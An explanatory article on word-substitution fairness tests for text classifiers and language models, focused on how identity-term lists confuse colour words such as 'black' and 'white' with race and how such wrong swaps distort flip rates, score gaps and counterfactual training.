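# Colour or race: ambiguous identity words in fairness tests of language models

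## How a word-substitution fairness test works

A substitution test checks whether software that reads or writes text treats social groups differently. A program takes a text that mentions one group, swaps in the word for another group, and compares a model's outputs for the two versions. Developers run such tests on the classifiers that screen online comments and on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The program swaps identity terms, which are words or phrases that can name a social group, such as "black", "gay" or "Muslim".

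A program that replaces "black" with "white" turns "The black driver was stopped" into "The white driver was stopped", and "The black car was stopped" into "The white car was stopped". The first swap changes the driver's race, while the second changes the car's colour. If a model scores the two driver sentences differently, that is some evidence about race, whereas a difference between the two car sentences is evidence about cars. But the program matches only the spelling of "black", so it makes both swaps and records both results under race.

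### From word list to comparison

The method in its present form comes from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), which studied toxicity classifiers. These models score how rude or hateful a text is, usually from 0 to 1. One rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Earlier work by Dixon and colleagues had traced such errors to the training data, in which words like "gay" appear unusually often in comments that human raters had labelled toxic. Garg and colleagues turned the comparison of such sentence pairs into a procedure that can be run on any collection of texts.

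A word-substitution test begins with a list of identity terms. One such list had 50 terms, 47 single words and three two-word phrases, taken from Dixon and colleagues. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) describes a set of lexicons, one per group, in which the lexicon for men includes "he", "him", "his" and "father". Someone has to decide which words belong and which word replaces which, and the choice is not always obvious. In the word pairs of *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), for example, "transition" is listed among the words about transgender people but has no plausible replacement, so the program leaves it unchanged. Those pairs served only as a baseline in an experiment, and the paper advises against using them unmodified in real fairness work.

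Next the program searches the texts for words on the list. LangFair, an open-source testing tool from the American healthcare company CVS Health, shows what this looks like in practice. In the company's walkthrough, CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, the search for race words runs over 50,000 prompts and finds 246 with a match, about one in two hundred. Everything the test later reports about race comes from those 246 prompts. (CVS Health recommends at least 1,000.)

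The program then swaps the terms. In Garg and colleagues' version, it takes every pair of terms on the list and replaces each occurrence of one with the other, and vice versa. If the text contains neither term, it makes no copy for that pair. With a list of 50 terms, a comment that contains only one of them therefore gives 49 copies. LangFair makes four versions of each matching prompt, one each for white, black, Hispanic and Asian. An original and its changed copy are called a counterfactual pair because the copy represents what the text would have been if it had mentioned another group.

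The model runs on both members of the pair, and the program compares the outputs. With a toxicity classifier, the program subtracts one score from the other. Free text is harder to compare. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) offers measures of how similar two answers are and of how much they differ in sentiment, meaning how positive or negative they sound. The two kinds of measure can give quite different impressions. In the walkthrough, answers to the white and black versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same content, but their sentiment differed by only 0.006. Some of the dissimilarity would presumably have appeared without the swap, because the example code sets the model to vary its wording from run to run and collects only one answer per prompt.

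### The gap and the flip rate

Write f(x) for the score that a model gives to a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of copies that the program makes from x. Garg and colleagues count a classifier as counterfactually fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every copy x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. If the copies come from swapping identity terms, they call the property counterfactual token fairness. (A token is the unit, roughly a word, into which a model splits text.) Since few real classifiers will pass on every pair, they also measure how far a model falls short:

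gap(x) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all copies x′ in Φ(x).

The gap for a whole collection is the average over all texts that have at least one copy.

The scores for "gay" and "straight" differ by |0.98 − 0.02| = 0.96, close to the largest gap possible. Garg and colleagues also give the classifier's scores for the same sentence with three other identity terms, which is enough to calculate an average.

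| Sentence | Toxicity score | Average gap to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.780 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.390 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.345 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.405 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.420 |

The sentence with "gay" differs from the others by 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, an average of 0.78. Across all five sentences, the gap averages 0.47. The same classifier had a much smaller gap of 0.14 on real forum comments that human raters had judged harmless. The researchers limited this test to comments of at most ten tokens, reasoning that a short text is more likely to still make sense after a swap. They focused on harmless comments because some pairs, especially insults, should not get equal scores.

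A model can violate the definition badly in a few cases and still have a low average gap. One pair whose scores differ by more than ε is enough to violate it, but if one comment in a hundred has a gap of 0.96 and the rest have none, the average gap is below 0.01.

A toxicity classifier gives a score, but many other systems give a decision. Testers evaluate these systems by their flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs on which the decision changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports flip rates for 18 language models that graded call-centre staff. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the agent's name, and counted how often the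 answers changed. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across the models.

A cut-off turns scores into decisions but discards the size of the differences between scores. The five sentences in the table form ten pairs. If a comment counts as toxic when it scores above 0.5, the decision flips in four of those pairs, all involving "gay", so the flip rate is 40%. The pair "Muslim" and "Christian" does not flip, although the scores are 0.42 apart, because both are below 0.5. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call the flip rate coarse because it misses real changes such as a fall in a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report the flip rate alongside an average score difference, which is essentially the 2018 gap.

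### Testing without a right answer

A tester of ordinary software usually knows what the program should output. For a language model, the correct output is often unclear or takes a lot of work to determine. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation that should hold between the outputs for related inputs, rather than checking each output on its own. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that computes cosines. A tester can check that cos(x) = cos(2π − x) without knowing the cosine of x, and if the program returns different numbers for the two angles, it has a bug.

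A word-substitution fairness test has the same structure as metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides into four phases: choosing source inputs, transforming them, running the system on both the original and transformed inputs, and checking that the outputs satisfy a chosen relation. In a substitution test, the transformation swaps identity terms, and the relation is that the outputs agree. For example, one of the eleven relations that Giramata and colleagues used on GPT-4 and Llama 3 replaces a young male nurse, praised for patient care, with a young female one and requires the sentiment of the model's two responses to match.

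This method is attractive mostly because nobody has to label the texts, so a tester can generate as many cases as computing resources allow. It also suits fairness testing particularly well, because identifying unfairness requires a comparison. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), points out that a tester cannot judge fairness from one output alone and has to consider inputs and outputs from different groups together.

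A classifier can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test checks only whether scores agree. Garg and colleagues built a variant of their classifier that replaces every identity term on its list with one neutral marker before scoring. Its gap on those terms is therefore always zero, which is a perfect result on the test. It gives "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score of 0.61, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags both sentences, though they are harmless.

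Researchers still use these tests on large language models. Of the 93 studies that Zheng and colleagues collected up to April 2026, 70 apply metamorphic testing to such models, and fairness is one of the five main areas of application. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, uses 9,346 case descriptions and copies of them with the patient's gender word and first name changed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) builds the comparison into training, with objectives meant to make a model behave alike on both members of a pair.

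### What the swap has to leave alone

In the cosine example, mathematics guarantees that the two outputs agree, but a word-substitution test has to assume that the swap changes only the group the text mentions. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* expresses this formally by treating a prompt as a demographic expression inserted into content and a template that both versions share. If the assumption holds, any systematic difference in output must come from the change of group.

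The test takes its name from counterfactual fairness, a more ambitious idea that Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Counterfactual fairness concerns a world in which a person belongs to another group and everything caused by that membership has changed too. Substitution tests are closer to what Chen and colleagues call causal fairness, a term they use for tests that change only the sensitive attribute. Garg and colleagues state that they change words in a text rather than anyone's identity, so they don't have to say what changing a person's race would mean.

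Even the modest version is difficult to satisfy. Because *EQUITRIAGE* changes the name and the gender word together, it needed extra runs on two of its models to separate the two effects. A deeper problem is that every swap also changes the wording, and models react to wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased a sentence, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference too small to tell from chance. Swaps can still detect bias, and the same method found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. But a raw flip rate, the share of answers that change after a swap, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changes its answer anyway. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how models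 simulate different groups' susceptibility to misinformation, cautions that a flip need not come from a stereotype and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness.

In all these cases the swap changes the group, along with something unwanted. But when a listed word is polysemous, meaning that it has several related senses, the swap may not change the group at all. "The black car was stopped" mentions no racial group before or after "black" becomes "white". The formula still returns a number, because the program makes a swapped copy of any sentence that contains a listed word, and a model will score any text. If a classifier gives the black car 0.10 and the white car 0.14, the difference of 0.04 enters the average with the same weight as a difference between two drivers. A comparison with paraphrases does not reveal the mistake, because paraphrases measure how much a model's score changes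 when the meaning stays the same, and this swap does change the meaning, by changing the colour of the car.

The problem also affects words that don't name colours. Swapping "straight" for "gay", the pair that made the method known, turns "Drive straight home" into "Drive gay home", which makes little sense. Garg and colleagues left the problem to later work, naming the polysemy of identity terms in their conclusion as a cause of "illogical substitutions". Tool makers have tended to leave it to the user to catch such errors. *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset*, a guide for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, warns that simple pattern matching may alter words that it should leave alone, and recommends checking that the changes make sense in context. Bouchard's list of the weaknesses of lexicons includes differences between languages and terminology that changes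 over time, but not words with two senses.

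## How word lists pick up colour words as if they named race

A substitution test changes only the words that its search finds, and most searches match words by spelling. Testers can compare a text with a list of terms in several ways, and each produces different errors with "black" and "white".

### From substrings to phrases

The crudest method, substring matching, looks for the letters of a term anywhere in the text, so it finds "black" inside "blackmail". Whole-word matching accepts a term only if it stands on its own, which excludes "blackmail" but also the plural "Blacks". To catch plurals, a program can first reduce every word to its dictionary form, which turns "Blacks" into "black". This also turns the verb in "he blacked out" into "black", a mistake that whole-word matching avoids. A fourth method searches only for listed phrases that combine the terms with nouns for people, such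 as "black woman" or "white voters".

The table shows what each method does with six short sentences if the program ignores capitals.

| Sentence | Mentions race? | Substring | Whole word | Dictionary form | Listed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He paid the blackmail. | no | match | – | – | – |
| The White House declined to comment. | no | match | match | match | – |
| Her white blood cells are low. | no | match | match | match | – |
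| Blacks could not vote. | yes | match | – | match | – |
| A black woman chaired the meeting. | yes | match | match | match | match |
| Ms Black chaired the meeting. | no | match | match | match | – |

Precision is the share of a search's matches that are right, and recall is the share of the right cases that it finds. Substring matching finds both mentions of race here but also returns four wrong matches, so its precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. Whole-word matching excludes "blackmail" but also misses "Blacks", so its precision falls to 25% and its recall to 50%. Matching dictionary forms gives 40% precision and 100% recall, and matching phrases gives 100% precision and 50% recall.

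Matching whole words instead of substrings helps much more on real text than these six sentences suggest. For human-labelled online comments, *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) reports 24,665 false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity when matching substrings, 4,523 when matching whole words and 4,079 when matching dictionary forms.

Case-sensitive matching only partly separates race from colour. A search for lower-case "black" and "white" would skip "White House" and "Ms Black", but it would also skip "Blacks". *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) illustrates the two senses with "Black people are friendly" and "The black dress is elegant". The lower-case search would skip the first sentence, which refers to race, and match the second, which refers to colour.

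### What phrases miss

Several studies of large text collections identify race by searching for phrases instead of single colour words. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, explains that "black" and "white" often do not indicate race, so it looks for phrases like "black man" and "white woman". *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) also combines racial words with "man", "woman", "people" and similar words. The word list in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023), a study of emotional bias in language models, includes "white-man", "white-people" and "whites" but not "white" by itself. Some of its terms for European Americans are ambiguous in other ways, such as "euro", which is also a currency, and the first names "frank", "hunter" and "holly", which are also ordinary words in lower-case text.

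Searching for phrases instead of single words finds far fewer texts. In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for Twitter users who state their race in their profile. About 2.67 million profiles contained a racial keyword, but only 122,000 (under 5%) had one directly before any of eight listed person nouns, as in "Black woman" or "Asian guy". In many of the other profiles, the keyword had nothing to do with the user's race. But the rule also misses "Black farmer", because "farmer" is not on the list, and "I am black", because no noun follows.

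Searching for phrases such as "an asian man" also yields an unusual sample of texts. In *The Pile*, the words near such phrases were negative on average for every racial group. *The Pile* suggests that this is because news articles often describe suspects in these terms. The words most strongly associated with "black" included "unarmed" and "criminal". A substitution test that relied on such phrases would therefore contain a lot of crime reporting, and its result might not hold for other writing about the same groups.

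Researchers can list the phrases to exclude instead of the phrases to keep. Nguyen, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between State-Level Racial Attitudes Assessed From Twitter Data*, collected 26 million tweets with 518 race-related keywords and excluded phrases such as "black smoke". Wood-Doughty and colleagues used Google's counts of common word pairs to compile a list of 286 two-word phrases to exclude, such as "black sheep". An exclusion list keeps "Black farmer", but it also keeps any colour phrase too rare or too new to be on the list.

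### The words that Meta left out

Another response is to leave the ambiguous words out of the results, as Meta did in 2023 when it described the training data of Llama 2, its family of language models. To measure how often the data mentioned different groups, Meta searched the English documents for terms from HolisticBias, a published vocabulary for describing people. It sorted the terms into five categories and listed the five most frequent in each, but left out a few, including "straight", "white" and "black", because they often do not refer to groups of people.

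The five race and ethnicity terms that remained were "european", "african", "asian", "latin" and "indigenous". "European" was in 20.7% of the documents with any race or ethnicity term, and "indigenous" in 3.7%. These figures cannot show how often the training data mention black people or white people, or which group they mention more. Meta noted that its five top terms for sexual orientation all relate to LGBTQ+ identities, but that is at least partly because it removed "straight". The ranking also still includes ambiguous words, such as "latin", which can mean the language of ancient Rome.

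The totals may still include the removed terms. A document can contain several terms, so the shares of the five terms in a category can add up to more than 100%. They do in three of the categories, but they fall far short of 100% in the two from which "black", "white" and "straight" were removed.

| Category | Documents with any term in the category | Sum of the shares of the five terms shown |
|---|---|---|
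| Gender and sex | 5.91% | 101.8% |
| Religion | 7.93% | 111.0% |
| Nationality | 14.83% | 112.2% |
| Race and ethnicity | 19.51% | 49.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 6.67% | 30.2% |

At least half of the documents in the race category therefore contain none of the five terms shown. They must contain other terms on the list, and any of those that Meta did not remove must be rarer than "indigenous". The most likely explanation is that most of these documents contain "black" or "white", and that Meta removed both words from the ranking but not from the total. If so, the 19.51% figure includes documents about black cars and white paint. The same reasoning applies to "straight", although Meta also removed a few terms that appeared under both gender and sexual orientation, which may explain some of that shortfall.

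### A Reddit study that kept "black"

For *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), Gunturi, Mun and colleagues looked for personal stories that Reddit users tell in reply to racial stereotypes. To find posts that express such stereotypes, they used a lexicon covering Black, Asian and Hispanic people. It includes the bare word "black", hundreds of slurs, and coded words such as "urban" and "jogger", which also have innocent uses.

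The researchers describe no rule for excluding words used only for colour, so a post about a black car matches too. They then kept only forums in which at least half the posts contained a term from the lexicon, and only posts with a story somewhere in the replies, which left 90,061 posts. For each one, a program took the first sentence with a lexicon term and measured how close its meaning was to short stereotyped sentences such as "They are lazy". About 26,000 posts were close enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then processed the full text of these posts and classified 3,600 as expressing a racial stereotype.

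A post about a black car would be unlikely to pass all of these steps, but some steps filter out colour uses better than others. A forum about black cats could easily pass the first one. The sentence comparison can also lose a relevant post, because the program compares the first matching sentence, which might be "I parked my black car", even if a stereotype comes later. Gunturi and colleagues do not report how many colour uses they found at any stage, so their study gives no error rate for the word.

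They can tolerate an ambiguous keyword because a match only selects a post for a model to check before the post is counted. The model also labels which group a stereotype is about, and for 41% of the 3,600 posts the label was none of the three groups in the lexicon. So even in posts about race, a matched word can be an unreliable sign of which group is concerned. A basic substitution test swaps the matched word and scores the result without first checking what the word means in the sentence.

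### How often the two words name colours

Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how often "black" and "white" refer to people, and how often to colours, in a given kind of text. The existing figures measure somewhat different things. A researcher could easily estimate the shares for "black" to within about five percentage points by labelling its sense in 400 random sentences from a collection.

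The closest figures for how often word lists mistake colour words for race come from Twitter profiles. Wood-Doughty and colleagues started with 2.50 million profiles that matched exactly one racial group, 81% of them through a term for black or white people. They removed profiles that also named other colours (314,000), profiles with one of 286 excluded phrases (281,000), and smaller numbers in which the keyword appeared before a plural noun or inside quotation marks. Together the four filters removed 784,000 profiles, or 31%.

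That 31% is not the share of colour uses, because the plural-noun filter also removes "white people", which refers to race but does not describe the profile's owner. The filters can also miss colour uses: "black coffee addict" would remain if "black coffee" were not on the list. In the researchers' hand check, the filters raised precision from 76.7% to 86.8%. The check covered only profiles that a separate scoring step had already picked out as likely self-descriptions, so 76.7% cannot be taken as the precision of the keywords alone.

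Medical text has a similar gap. In *C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 17,281 sentences from hospital discharge summaries and found that 4,834 (28%) mentioned a patient's race, ethnicity, country of origin or language. This figure doesn't show how often either colour word refers to race, because it also counts sentences such as "Pt speaks fluent Russian". The sample also deliberately favoured sentences with racial keywords, though it included some without any.

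In *AskDoc*, Gupta (2025) found "white" and "black" used for both race and colour in a set of 177,850 posts from a Reddit forum for medical questions. One post begins "33/F black 150 lbs" and later describes a lump with "a white discharge". Searching the whole post for race words would find two races. Gupta therefore searched only within ten words of the poster's stated gender, and found a race in 19% of posts. In a check of 100 posts, the method was right about race 99% of the time, but a program that always answered "unknown" would be right for roughly 81% of posts. The method would still label the poster of "24F, white discharge for a week" as a white woman. Gupta does not report how many posts contain "white" or "black" outside the ten-word window, which would be the most useful figure here.

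The share is bound to vary by source, because it depends on what people are writing about. Image captions and product reviews mostly describe objects, often by colour. In a medical note, a doctor may state the patient's race once, if at all, but refer repeatedly to white blood cells or black stools. In comments on political news, "black" and "white" are much more likely to refer to voters or suspects. *What's In My Big Data?* provides some direct evidence of such differences. "Black" and other words for describing objects are common in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, but much less common in C4, a collection of web pages. A tester therefore could not safely apply the share measured in one source to another.

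### Other ambiguous identity terms

"Indian" causes a different kind of error. It can refer to people from India or to indigenous peoples of the Americas, so a program may swap the wrong group even when the word refers to people. Gunturi and colleagues list it under Asian, while Meta counted it as a nationality. It also appears in place names, and Nguyen and colleagues had to exclude "Indian Rd." from their tweets. Abbreviations are even more ambiguous. "AA" stands for African American in the hospital notes and in Gupta's search patterns, but elsewhere it can mean Alcoholics Anonymous or a battery size.

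"Blind", "old" and "straight" don't always name an identity, even before a noun for a person. "A blind reviewer" is usually someone who does not know whose work they are judging, "an old friend" may be 25, and "a straight talker" is someone who speaks frankly, whatever their sexuality.

The problem also occurs in other languages, though the details vary with grammar. Spanish uses the same adjective in "una mujer negra" (a black woman) and "una camisa negra" (a black shirt). A Spanish phrase list normally has to put the adjective after the noun, and it needs masculine, feminine, singular and plural forms. German joins adjectives and nouns into single words, so substring matching finds "schwarz" (black) in "Schwarzarbeit" (undeclared work) and "weiß" (white) in "Weißwein" (white wine).

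## What a wrong swap does to the score

Wrongly swapping a colour word can raise or lower a model's flip rate, depending on the text and how the model reacts. A flip is evidence of unfairness only if the swap changes only the group and the right answer stays the same. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* sets both conditions for classifiers. A colour swap never changes the group, and some colour swaps also change the right answer.

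### Four kinds of wrong swap

| What the swap does | Original | Copy | Should the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact | Black to move and mate in two. | White to move and mate in two. | Depends on the task |
| Breaks a fixed name | The White House declined to comment. | The Black House declined to comment. | Unclear |
| Changes the right answer | Can I eat the black mould on my Camembert? | Can I eat the white mould on my Camembert? | Yes |
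| Changes nothing that matters | The black car was stopped. | The white car was stopped. | No |

In the chess example, whether the changed fact matters depends on the task. If Black can force mate in two moves, White usually can't do the same from that position, so a program that solves chess problems should treat the two versions differently, but a toxicity classifier should score them alike. The broken name is harder to judge because there is no Black House. A model might take the copy for a misprint or for the name of a nightclub, and the tester learns nothing about race either way.

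The rind of a Camembert is a white mould, so the right answers to the two cheese questions are no and yes. On pairs like this, a model that answers both questions correctly changes its answer after the swap, so it scores worse than a less competent model that ignores colour and gives the same answer twice.

The first three kinds of swap often cause false alarms, because a change in the model's output may be justified. The car swap mostly dilutes the score, because the model gives the same output twice, which adds a pair to the total without adding a flip. But any of these pairs can have either effect. A toxicity classifier will probably rate both chess sentences harmless, so that pair dilutes its flip rate. The output for the car sentences can also flip for no good reason, as some answers did after only a paraphrase in Yang and colleagues' medical exam experiment.

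In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a swap changes "white" to "black" in "the white pawn attacked the black bishop", so that both pieces are black. They point out that if a model's output changes after such a swap, it is hard to tell whether the model is unfair or the new text has a different right answer.

Other ambiguous words cause false alarms too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) provides word lists for six attributes, including disability. The disability list replaces "slow" with "fast" and "problems" with "solutions", so a review of a slow film with many problems becomes a review of a fast film with many solutions. A sentiment classifier can correctly label these two reviews differently, but the test counts the difference as disability bias. Lohia uses a grammar checker and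 language models to remove unrealistic copies, but these may not remove "a fast film" because it is good English.

### How the two senses mix in the flip rate

Suppose a search finds n texts that contain "black" or "white", and each text uses the word in only one sense. Let p be the share of texts with the race sense, r the flip rate on those texts, and c the flip rate on the texts with the colour sense. The race texts produce p·n·r flips and the colour texts produce (1 − p)·n·c. Adding the two and dividing by n gives the flip rate D that the tester measures:

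D = p·r + (1 − p)·c

The tester wants to know r but sees only D. Subtracting r from both sides gives the size of the error:

D − r = (1 − p)·(c − r)

The measured rate is therefore too high if the model flips more often on texts about colour than on texts about race, and too low if it flips less often. The average score gap also splits into a colour part and a race part, because it too is an average over texts.

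In this invented example, two models run on the same 1,000 texts, of which 400 use the race sense, so p = 0.4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on race texts (r) | 10% | 4% |
| Flip rate on colour texts (c) | 1% | 12% |
| Flips among the 400 race texts | 40 | 16 |
| Flips among the 600 colour texts | 6 | 72 |
| Measured flip rate (D) | 4.6% | 8.8% |

Model A flips on race two and a half times as often as model B, but model B's measured flip rate is almost twice as high. A company that accepted any model with a measured rate below 5% would approve A and reject B. Model B's flips on colour might even be justified, if many of the texts contain questions like the one about the cheese.

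The ranking can reverse with much smaller differences on colour. Model A's r is 6 points higher than model B's, so B looks worse whenever its c exceeds A's by more than 6 × p/(1 − p) points. When p = 0.4, this threshold is 4 points, so B would look worse with a c of just over 5%. With the values of c in the table, the ranking is correct only if p is above about 65%.

Real differences between models can be smaller than those in this example. To make models fairer, Qian and colleagues trained them on altered texts, and the average flip rate fell by 0.84 points. They made their copies with a trained rewriting model, which is meant to recognise when a word refers to people. In a test that used a plain word list, with p = 0.4, a difference of 1.4 points in c alone would also produce a 0.84-point change.

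A tester can also dilute the score by including texts that mention no group. Qian and colleagues avoid this by calculating the flip rate only on examples that contain demographic information. But if a tester selects those examples by matching words against a list, texts that use a listed word to mean a colour will remain.

The way a tester counts flips can increase the effect of wrong swaps on the score. Lohia counts a text as flipped if at least one of its copies flips. If each of k copies flips independently with probability q, the text counts as flipped with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For a colour text with q = 2%, this probability is 2% with one copy and 5.9% with three.

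On 50,000 film reviews, Lohia found a race flip rate of 4.38% when swapping one word at a time and 7.2% when also swapping several at once. The second method makes more copies, which gives every wrong swap more chances to flip a review, but Lohia takes the higher rate as a sign that this method finds more bias. The race list contains "black" and "white" on their own, and film reviewers often write about black comedies and black-and-white films.

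### Limits on the flip rate for race

A tester who knows D and p, but not c, can still work out a range for r. Solving the equation for r gives

r = (D − (1 − p)·c) / p

If no colour text flips, then c = 0 and all the flips come from race texts, so r = D/p. If every colour text flips, then c = 1 and r = (D − (1 − p))/p. Since r also has to lie between 0 and 1, the limits are

max(0, (D − (1 − p))/p) ≤ r ≤ min(1, D/p)

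If the measured flip rate is 10%, again as an illustration, and p = 0.4, r can be anywhere from 0 to 25%, so the model may never react to race or may react in a quarter of the race texts. If p = 0.95 instead, r lies between about 5.3% and 10.5%.

The lower limit is above zero only when D is greater than 1 − p, that is, when the flip rate exceeds the share of colour texts. With a flip rate of 10%, the limit is above zero only if more than 90% of the texts use the race sense. Otherwise the colour texts could account for every flip.

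Social scientists face the same problem when they know, for example, what share of a district's residents belong to a group and what share of all residents voted, but not how many members of the group voted. According to *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), Duncan and Davis published limits for such cases in 1953 that require no further assumptions. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) gives similar limits for the difference between two groups' averages and notes that nobody can tighten them without more information. With D = 10% and p = 0.4, r − c could be anywhere from −16.7 to +25 percentage points.

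One way to get an exact answer is to assume that the rates stay the same across different collections of text. Goodman proposed a method of this kind for areas, also in 1953. Suppose model A scores 4.6% on a collection with p = 0.4 and 8.2% on another with p = 0.8. The two equations are

0.4r + 0.6c = 4.6%
0.8r + 0.2c = 8.2%

and their only solution is r = 10% and c = 1%. The assumption is a strong one, however. If one collection consists of image captions and the other of political comments, a model could easily react to race more in one than in the other. Labelling a sample by hand is safer, because the tester can then estimate p and also count the flips among the race texts directly.

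### When the word does refer to people

Even if a tester removed every colour pair, some of the remaining flips would be justified. Garg and colleagues use the term asymmetric counterfactuals for pairs that mention different groups and deserve different outputs. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use only the first as an insult, and it works only because "gay" also names a group. A toxicity classifier that gave both sentences the same score would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

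The usual precaution of testing mainly on harmless comments does not catch every wrong swap. Garg and colleagues note that a harmless comment about "black power" is more likely to become toxic when a swap turns it into one about "white power", a white supremacist slogan. A sense filter would keep this pair because both phrases refer to people.

Lohia gives another example: "History of our nation only started when the white man arrived." Lohia's method can change two words at once and produce a version about "the black woman". The original refers to European colonisers and dismisses the people who lived in the country before them. The copy describes no recognisable event and loses most of the insult along with the reference to colonisation. Lohia leaves the factual correctness of such copies to future work.

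Changed facts are common even when people write the copies. Qian and colleagues had experts check 300 pairs from a large set written by crowdworkers, and they found a changed fact in 44.7% of the pairs. Many of these changes were harmless, such as turning Queen Victoria into a King Victor. A few swaps, however, produced a new slur, "black-trash" from "white-trash", or turned "white supremacy" into "cherokee supremacy". The researchers removed 43 examples of these two kinds. "White" refers to race in both original phrases, but each phrase has a meaning and history that do not carry over to another group.

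How often the right answer changes depends heavily on the task. An expert labelled 125 examples from five standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or grammar, after Qian and colleagues' rewriting model had altered them. The expert's label matched the original answer in 116 cases, and most of the nine disagreements came from errors already in the source data. Open-ended requests are different. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a paper by Meta researchers, covers 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender, which a language model sorted using rules developed with domain experts.

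| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should be the same | 1,737 | 67% |
| The answers should differ | 379 | 15% |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | 18% |

A request for notable female filmmakers, for example, needs a different list from a request for male ones. If a tester counted every difference as unfair, a model that answered every prompt correctly would fail on at least 15% of the pairs.

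Many fairness tests do count differences in this way. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They then wrote questions whose correct answers differ by group, such as which religious groups a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring a director. In late 2024 they gave three large models these questions with instructions to be unbiased, and the instructions nearly always made the answers worse. Some models that had correctly named women as overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither men nor women were.

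### Wrong swaps as training data

Developers also train models on swapped copies to make them react less to identity terms. In the simplest method, counterfactual augmentation, they add the copies to the training data with the same labels as the originals. If the original question is about black mould on a Camembert and its label is "unsafe", the copy trains the model to classify the normal white rind as unsafe too.

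Garg and colleagues proposed another method, counterfactual logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = classification loss + λ·|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, x′ is a randomly chosen copy of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training reduces the penalty by moving the scores for x and x′ closer together, so the model learns to answer both cheese questions alike.

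In their experiments, a toxicity classifier trained with a strong penalty for scoring swapped pairs differently gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same low score of 0.14. But on comments with identity terms, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original classifier had caught, while correcting 20 of the original's errors. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, but none of the 20, had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that the comment and its swapped version deserved different scores.

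The penalty had also made the identity terms almost interchangeable inside the model. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.87, where 1 means that two words' vectors point in the same direction. When the researchers applied the penalty only to harmless comments, the similarity still reached 0.81. This suggests that choosing training pairs carefully would not fully protect the colour sense in this type of model, which starts with one vector per word for all its meanings. Even if the training sentences are only about people, bringing the vectors for "black" and "white" together also makes the model worse at distinguishing a black car from a white one. Newer language models adjust a word's vector to its context, so they have a better chance of keeping the senses apart.

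Lohia's version of augmentation adds only the copies that flipped, which can concentrate the errors. In the invented example above, model B flips on 88 texts, 72 of them about colour. About 82% of the copies added to its training data would train it to ignore colours, although colour texts make up only 60% of the matches. Retraining would lower its flip rate even if its treatment of race stayed the same. On the film reviews, Lohia's retraining lowered the race flip rate from 7.8% to 3.8% and accuracy by 2.1%, but these figures do not show how much of either change came from colour words.

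Some evidence suggests that training on altered text need not do much damage. When Qian and colleagues did this, average accuracy on six language tasks fell by less than one percentage point. But the model that rewrote their text had learned from human examples, and tasks such as judging grammar seldom depend on the colour of an object.

The Meta researchers use a simpler swap on the answers a model writes during training. A program exchanges "black" and "white" in each answer but leaves fixed phrases such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, then rates both versions. The researchers chose fixed rules because the program has to process every answer, and a language model would cost much more.

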